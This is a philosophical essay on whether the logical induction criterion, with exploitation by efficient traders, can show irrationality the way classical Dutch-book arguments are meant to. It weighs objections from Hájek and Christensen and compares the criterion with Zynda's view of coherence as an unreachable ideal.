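The formula does not measure every departure from conditionalization. Suppose the doctor's credence in the infection will be 0.4 after either result. The average of her later credences is 0.4, the same as today's, so *D* is 0. But she still loses $0.10 to the Lewis–Teller book, because it uses a ticket on "positive and infected", and the theorem covers only contracts on the infection and on the test result. This restriction suits the machine-learning models the theorem is meant for. Many of them give a prediction for the test and a further prediction after each result, but no separate probability for the two events together, so they have no earlier conditional price to depart from.

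Their experiments support the earlier point that a model can be accurate without being coherent. They estimated a ratio related to *D*, because *D* itself is hard to estimate from a limited number of updates. The ratio compares the systematic part of a model's changes with the part that responds to new data. TabPFN, a model trained in advance to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate on seven of eight data sets, in one of its two versions. On all five classification data sets, its ratio was at least about ten times that of an older and generally less accurate approximation. In a separate test of how models choose which data to collect next, the ratio tracked how much incoherence distorted the models' comparisons between options. It did not predict the loss from a changed choice, which depended on accuracy.

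Under bounded liability the same book can be repeated, but the doctor's total loss never exceeds the money she started with. If *D* is 0.1 at every update and she never learns from her losses, she has about $39 of her $100 left after ten updates and about $9 after twenty-five. In logical induction the trader may risk only a bounded sum, while the reasoner has no such limit and must keep trading at her prices however much she has already lost. Exploitation requires unbounded gains, so no trader could exploit a reasoner who stopped trading when her money ran out.

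## Whether the weakened argument still shows irrationality

No trader can exploit a reasoner who refuses to trade, and no bookmaker can win money from her. But if she assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, refusing to bet does not change those beliefs. Anyone who infers irrationality from a loss therefore has to explain what the loss has to do with the beliefs. Some defenders of the classical argument have answered that losing money is bad for the person who loses it, and others that a sure loss reveals beliefs that imply a set of prices is fair when it cannot be. Garrabrant and colleagues support their criterion partly by analogy with the classical argument, so the analogy works only if at least one of these explanations also applies to limited traders.

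### Losing money

Taken literally, the classical argument is a warning about bookmakers, and Hájek doubts that such a warning could tell anyone what to believe. A traveller can rule out a painful death in Venice by never going there, but that is no reason to stay away unless such a death is likely enough. Similarly, an incoherent person should ask how likely she is to meet a bettor who wants her money and will take whichever side of each bet makes her lose. The probability axioms give her no reason to expect one. Even certain losses might not show a fault in her beliefs. Hájek borrows an example from Christensen in which a police force tortures everyone whose credences break the axioms. Incoherence would then be very imprudent, but this would not show that the credences were bad as beliefs.

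These objections apply equally to traders, and using limited traders adds another. The trader that enforces additivity in the limit needs a starting day that perhaps nobody can work out. A reasoner can therefore be exploitable even though nobody will ever be able to write the program that exploits her.

The size of a reasoner's losses is also a poor guide to whether she fails the criterion. Suppose one reasoner loses $1 million on her first day and never makes another mistake, while a second loses one cent every century forever. Only the first can be a logical inductor, yet the second will take ten billion years to lose as much. Hájek points out that in the classical setting, too, a sure loss is not the worst financial choice, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. If irrationality consisted in losing money, the criterion would often classify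 the wrong person as irrational.

Repeated trading does remove one problem with the practical reading. On that reading, a rash guess of 0 can be safe where a sensible 0.1 is not, as with the digit of π. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same gap between the prudent price and the reasonable credence for any sentence that must be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood.

An inflexible guess about one digit is safe if it happens to be right, but this does not protect an agent who has to keep posting prices. Suppose she prices "the digit of π in position 2<sup>*n*</sup> is a 7" at 0 on every day *n*. A trader can take a free ticket each day, and if 7s keep turning up, its winnings grow without limit while it risks nothing. If she instead prices the claims at 0.1 and no efficient method can predict the digits, no efficient trader can exploit her this way.

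### Prices that cannot be fair

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, rejects the idea that incoherence is a fault in a person's preferences. Ramsey and de Finetti defined credences by preferences between bets, so for them a fault in credences was also a fault in preferences. Christensen replies that if there were beings with beliefs but no preferences, something would surely be wrong with those who thought *P* more likely than "*P* or *Q*".

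He also argues that the definition undermines itself. The axioms are interesting as rules only if a person can break them, for instance by believing *P* strongly without believing "*P* or *Q*" strongly enough. If that is possible, a person can also believe *P* strongly without preferring a prize that depends on *P*. Credences and betting preferences are then separate states of mind that usually go together.

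Christensen replaces the definition with a claim about justification. Other things being equal, a credence of 2/3 *sanctions as fair* a bet at odds of 2 to 1. The person may still have good reason to turn the bet down, such as a dislike of risk. His argument then has three steps:

1. A credence sanctions as fair the odds that match it.
2. If someone can work out by reasoning alone how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, there is something wrong with those odds.
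3. If a single set of beliefs sanctions all the odds in the set, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

Nobody has to place a bet, and reasoning alone can find the problem, so it does not lie in how the world turned out. Christensen says this is not a conclusive proof. He thinks it shows that the probability axioms fit well with things people already believe about fair bets, including people who have never heard of the axioms.

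Critics doubt that Christensen's argument avoids relying on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that beliefs sanction bets only in combination with what a person values, and that beliefs can sanction two bets separately without sanctioning them together. In 2004 Christensen restricted the first step to "simple agents", who care only about money and value each dollar equally, and then argued that credences that are defective in a simple agent are defective in everyone. The encyclopedia argues in reply that the defect might lie in the combination of the simple agent's credences and preferences, so other people could have the same credences without the defect.

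Even if the argument works for rain, it does not carry over to limited traders as it stands, because it also counts against logical inductors. The price of 0.1 for the 87,653rd digit of π is defective by Christensen's second step, since anyone can calculate the digit by reasoning alone and choose the winning side of the bet. A logical inductor for arithmetic has prices like this every day. If the second step holds for all reasoning, however long, then a logical inductor's beliefs are always defective and the criterion is too weak.

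One remedy is to judge fairness by what a reasoner could know so far. Richard Pettigrew similarly counts a sure loss as a sign of irrationality only if it occurs in every world that is possible as far as the agent can tell. We can take these to be the plausible worlds, and a price of 0.1 is then fair until a proof of the digit's value is published. By the second step, odds are faulty only if they guarantee a loss in every plausible world.

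Christensen's argument works well in this form, but it supports a test of each day's prices against that day's plausible worlds, which is much stricter than the logical induction criterion. A reasoner who prices rain and no rain at 0.6 each loses $0.20 in every plausible world today, and her beliefs today sanction both prices. By the revised second step, something is wrong with those beliefs, whatever she does tomorrow. She can still be a logical inductor, though, if she corrects the prices at some point.

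### Faults in a rule

The criterion applies to an infinite sequence of prices, but Christensen's third step requires a single set of beliefs. In 1991 he denied that bets made at different times reveal a general kind of irrationality. In 1996 he saw a way to move the later bets to the earlier time, at least for someone who has settled on a rule for changing her credences.

The doctor prices the infection given a positive test at 0.6, and plans to lower her credence in the infection to 0.4 if the test is positive. In the usual book, the bettor waits for the result before he buys her ticket back, but in Christensen's version he can make all the bets today. If she regards 0.4 as the reasonable credence to have after a positive test, her plan sanctions a bet today at that price, conditional on a positive test, while her present credences sanction the same bet at 0.6. The bettor sells her the conditional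 ticket at $0.60, buys an identical one from her at $0.40, and sells her the usual side ticket for $0.10, which pays $0.20 if the test is positive. She loses $0.10 whatever the result.

Christensen prefers this version partly because it makes fewer assumptions about what she will learn. But it applies only if she is committed to the plan. His example is a man who would become sure that a friend will give up smoking if he heard that the friend was trying, but only because the news would move him. Because the man is not committed to changing his mind this way, his disposition to do so sanctions no bets today. Christensen admits that he cannot say exactly what kind of commitment is needed. He also hesitates to call the fault an inconsistency, and says instead that the rule fails to fit the credences.

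A market is a rule of this kind, because a single program sets the prices for every day. If a reasoner endorses her program as a reasonable way to form beliefs, she can be at fault for the whole series of prices even when each day's beliefs look acceptable. This bridge premise is the most promising one for cases where traders profit from prices that never stop swinging, or from a change of mind that follows the same pattern after every proof. It concerns her method rather than her beliefs on any one day, and it applies only if she endorses that method. Someone whose credences simply drift may not have endorsed any method.

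The premise doesn't cover traders who win only in some plausible worlds. The reasoner who treats undecided sentences as fair coins has coherent prices that never change, and a trader exploits her by buying tickets on ever longer runs of heads. No collection of these bets, however large, guarantees her a loss. She would be at fault only if accepting an infinite series of bets were a fault, and philosophers have good reasons to doubt that. Hájek quotes Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who conclude that a person can be "perfectly rational" while open to an infinite Dutch book. He also describes a 1999 result by Vann McGee showing that anyone who spreads her credence over infinitely many possibilities, and for whom some further outcome can always matter more, is open to such a book. Since it would be foolish to rule out all but finitely many possibilities, some infinite books do not seem to show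 irrationality.

So neither explanation of the bridge premise applies to the coin reasoner. A defender of the criterion would need a further principle, perhaps that nobody should offer odds that lengthen without limit against a pattern that no proof will ever exclude. That may be good advice to a mathematician choosing which axioms to take seriously. But it is advice about keeping an open mind, and someone with excellent evidence that a coin is fair does not seem irrational for ignoring it.

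### Bets that guarantee a gain

Hájek has another objection, which would defeat the classical argument even if the loss mattered. Every Dutch book can be reversed into a set of bets that guarantees a gain, which he calls a *Czech book*. The reasoner with prices of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain loses $0.20 if she buys both tickets, but gains $0.20 if she sells both. If openness to a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, openness to a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent. The two arguments have the same form and cancel out as long as people trade only at prices that exactly match their credences.

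The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hájek's repair, which lets the reasoner accept bets that are fair *or favourable* by her own credences. Suppose she has coherent credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and someone offers her a $1 ticket on each for $0.40. Buying both earns her $0.20 for certain, so coherent people can have sure gains too. They can't have sure losses, because each bet they accept has an average result of zero or more by their own probabilities, and a set of bets with that average cannot lose in every case. Since only incoherent people are open to sure losses, the two arguments no longer cancel.

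Both the objection and the repair apply to the logical induction criterion. Reversing all the orders of a trader that exploits a reasoner produces a benefactor, a trader from which the reasoner can gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount. The benefactor is just as efficient as the exploiter, and its orders vary just as continuously with the prices. By the same reversal, if an efficient benefactor exists, so does an efficient exploiter. At exact prices, a logical inductor is therefore protected from exploiters and benefactors alike, but a reasoner who prices "1+1=2" at $0.50 forever is open to both. Someone could argue, with as much force as before, that she should keep that price in the hope of meeting a trader who sells her a ticket every day.

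If traders may also offer a reasoner better terms than her own prices, a generous trader can buy a ticket from her each day for $0.10 above her price and sell it back at her price. Any reasoner, including a logical inductor, can therefore make unlimited gains. But no generous trader can exploit a logical inductor. If one could, a trader who made the same trades at her exact prices would do at least as well in every plausible world on every day, and so would exploit her too, which the criterion rules out. Again, everyone is open to unlimited gains, but only reasoners who fail the criterion are open to unlimited losses at the hands of efficient traders.

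The repair is mathematically complete, but it leaves open whether a possible loss shows a fault. An incoherent person surrounded by benefactors would do well, as the encyclopedia points out, so the possibility of a loss cannot by itself make her irrational.

### No fault without the ability

The best argument for the weaker test starts from the principle that people are not at fault for failing to do what they could not have done, and it does not need an account of the loss. No program can compute coherent prices for arithmetic, so if incoherence is always a fault, every reasoner that could be built is at fault whatever it does. A computable reasoner can meet the weaker test, however, because computable logical inductors exist.

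The test also gives a better account of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that trying to remove every hidden logical error would be hopeless and counterproductive for most people. It also says that a person who avoids inconsistency by refusing to hold an opinion is not more rational than one who weighs incomplete evidence and falls short of certainty in a logical truth. The logical induction criterion likewise rules out pricing every claim at 0.5 forever, because a reasoner has to use the evidence she has time to use.

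Garrabrant and colleagues also argue from consequences, citing ten further properties that a reasoner has if it is computable and hard to exploit. These include coherence in the limit, trust in one's later beliefs, and calibration, meaning that claims priced at 0.3 turn out true about 30% of the time.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the way a single ban on Dutch books supports all of Bayesian probability theory. This way of arguing is reasonable and resembles Christensen's testing of a formal rule against particular judgments. Many of the desiderata are decades old, so they were not invented to suit the algorithm.

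The argument supports a charge of irrationality less well than it seems to. It shows that any reasoner who passes the test has the ten properties, though some only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well those are achieved. But the bridge premise is that any reasoner who fails the test has something wrong with her, and a reasoner might fail despite having many of the good properties. For example, the limit prices of a logical inductor, used from the first day, are coherent and rule out no computable pattern, yet an efficient trader exploits them.

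The list of desirable properties can't settle the matter by itself either, because nobody can satisfy all of it. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who confirms more and more instances of a general claim, and eventually all of them, should become certain of the claim. No computable method can have both this property and coherence in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues chose to give up Gaifman's property. Someone who valued certainty about true generalisations more than coherence could give up coherence instead, and the principle that nobody is required to do the impossible would not settle which choice was right.

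### A reasoner must be slower than her bettors

The appeal to what reasoners can do is limited, because the definitions imply that no reasoner whose prices an efficient program can compute satisfies the logical induction criterion. Suppose there were such a program. For each day *n*, take the sentence "the reasoner's price for this sentence on day *n* is below $0.50". A trader can run the program to find the price before placing its order. If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and the trader buys a ticket; otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells one. Either way it makes at least $0.50 when the deductive process settles the sentence. If it waits for that before trading again, it never risks more than $0.50, so it exploits the reasoner.

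The ban on abrupt orders doesn't help her, because it covers orders that jump when the price changes, and this trader's order for the day is a fixed number worked out in advance. The argument needs only axioms that can describe computations, such as those of Peano arithmetic.

So no reasoner whose prices are efficiently computable can be a logical inductor for arithmetic. A logical inductor must take longer to set its prices than any of its traders could spend predicting them. A person or machine that thinks in polynomial time will therefore fail a test against polynomial-time traders, however well they use their time. The principle that nobody is at fault for what they could not do excuses them from this criterion, just as it excused them from coherence.

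A defender can answer by matching the reasoner against weaker traders. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for its convenient mathematical properties and do not insist on it. This is a good answer, but it replaces one standard with many, because each reasoner would have to resist some class of traders weaker than herself, and nothing in the argument determines how much weaker.

Critics can also object that a trader limited to *n*<sup>100</sup> steps counts as efficient, even though on day 10 it may take 10<sup>100</sup> steps, far more than any physical computer could carry out. It would be strange to call someone irrational because such a trader could beat her, and stranger still if the verdict depended on which class made the proofs easiest. Defenders can reply that some limit on traders is unavoidable, given the argument above, and that the classical test also requires a choice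 the betting argument doesn't settle, namely which logic determines the possible cases. That reply justifies having a limit, but not this particular one. It is reasonable to conclude that exploitability comes in degrees. Losing for ever to a trader who only buys tickets on published theorems is a serious fault, whereas losing for ever to one that needs 10<sup>100</sup> steps is hardly a fault at all.

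### Finite losses and finite conduct

The criterion permits any finite loss, even a million dollars lost on an obvious truth. Some tolerance is unavoidable, though this much looks like a serious defect. Suppose the trader from the previous argument has the answers for the first two million sentences written into its code, so that it doesn't have to run the reasoner's program. It is then efficient however slow the reasoner is, and it wins at least $1 million from her. The same method works for any sum and any computable reasoner, so every computable reasoner would fail a test that set one maximum loss for all traders.

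The test need not permit every finite loss to every trader. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct has a ceiling on each trader's winnings at each budget, such as $6,144 for the tenth trader on its list with a budget of $1. One could use these ceilings as a stricter test, which a reasoner fails on the first day that any trader on the list exceeds one of its ceilings in some plausible world. The algorithm passes this test, so passing is possible. Every reasoner who passes is also a logical inductor, because a trader that could exploit her would exceed its ceiling when given a large enough budget. A reasoner who fails does so on a definite date. For example, if the tenth trader has a budget of $1 and buys one ticket a day on "0=0 or 0≠0" from a reasoner who prices everything at 0, she fails after about seventeen years.

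The ceilings depend on the order of the list, so a different order would give a different date, and for most traders they are too high to matter in practice. But they show that computability alone does not explain why the criterion sets no limit on finite losses, and that a defender who objects to this can add limits.

The criterion can also be defended against the charge that it finds no fault with any finite stretch of behavior, because it judges programs. A program that will price everything at 0.5 forever is already defective, and a person can prove this by reading the code, without waiting for any trades. Statisticians evaluate methods in the same way when they ask whether an estimate would converge with unlimited data.

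The reply partly succeeds for a machine with known code, though we can't always determine whether the machine meets the criterion. Given any computer program *M*, one can write a market that copies a logical inductor until *M* stops and then prices everything at 0.5. This market meets the criterion exactly when *M* never stops, and no general method can determine whether a program stops. The reply is much less successful for people, because nobody has a person's code, and a finite record of her credences fits both rules that meet the criterion and rules that fail it. Hájek mentions a related dispute, started by Saul Kripke, about what it means to follow one rule rather than another. So the criterion can't be used to judge whether any actual person is irrational, and doing so requires another test.

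### Coherence as an ideal

A rival view keeps coherence as the ideal but denies that falling short of it is always a fault. The philosopher Lyle Zynda defended this view in a 1996 paper, arguing that an ideal nobody can reach may still guide people, as long as there is a sensible way to say that one imperfect reasoner comes closer to it than another. Graded measures of incoherence are attempts to make that comparison precise.

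The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that coherence may be one ideal among several, and that these can conflict. A person who doubts a long theorem because she has checked only half the proof is incoherent, but she may have managed her opinions as well as anyone could with her time and evidence. Simon Huttegger likewise accepts that incoherence departs from an ideal but denies that it must be irrational all things considered. On this view, a Dutch book is a reason to look for an improvement, and whether a person deserves criticism depends on how hard it would have been for her to make the improvement.

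Zynda's condition is hard to satisfy for mathematics. For the digit of π, the nearest coherent price to 0.1 is either 0 or 1, and only somebody who knows the digit can say which. If a reasoner who doesn't know it moves from 0.1 to 0, she gets closer to the ideal by luck if the digit is not a 7, and further away if it is. She ought to end up at the ideal price, but she can't tell which way to move. Logical induction is better on this point because it rewards using the patterns she can find.

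The two views are closer than they first appear. A logical inductor's prices approach coherence, so it does what Zynda asks of a limited reasoner, although no one can say how quickly. They conflict over particular cases:

| Reasoner | Coherence as an ideal | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rain and no rain at 0.6 each for one day | Falls short, and could easily do better | Can pass |
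| Prices each distant digit of π being a 7 at 0.1, while no efficient method can predict the digits | Falls short, with a good excuse | Can pass |
| Treats undecided sentences as fair coins for ever | Fully coherent | Fails |

In the first case, ordinary judgment favours the ideal, because the reasoner could see her mistake with a moment's thought. In the second, the criterion seems right that the reasoner is not at fault, though the ideal gives much the same result if we excuse her for falling short of it. The third case is the real test, because if the reasoner's beliefs are as good as beliefs can be, then exploitation by an efficient trader does not imply irrationality. Neither bridge premise applies to her, which suggests that the ideal is right here too, unless someone can show independently that being certain the coin will not land heads forever is a mistake.

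Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of calling someone irrational. If the purpose is to blame the reasoner, the standard must be one she could have met, so it cannot be coherence about arithmetic. If the purpose is only to rank one state of belief above another, an unreachable ideal will do, just as a perfect score is useful in a sport where no one has achieved it. Zynda's ideal can therefore be used to rank states of belief, and a reachable standard to assign blame.

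Mathematics could settle some of the remaining questions. The case for the ideal would be stronger if someone found a measure of distance on which a limited reasoner could always tell, from what she has already proved, which change would bring her closer. Distance from the nearest average of the day's plausible worlds has this property for errors she can detect, but it treats every price for an unproved digit as equally good. The case for the reachable standard would be stronger if someone found an algorithm that runs in a realistic time, resists a realistic class of traders and has useful limits on its early losses. Nobody will know how demanding a standard real reasoners could meet until someone measures the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence.
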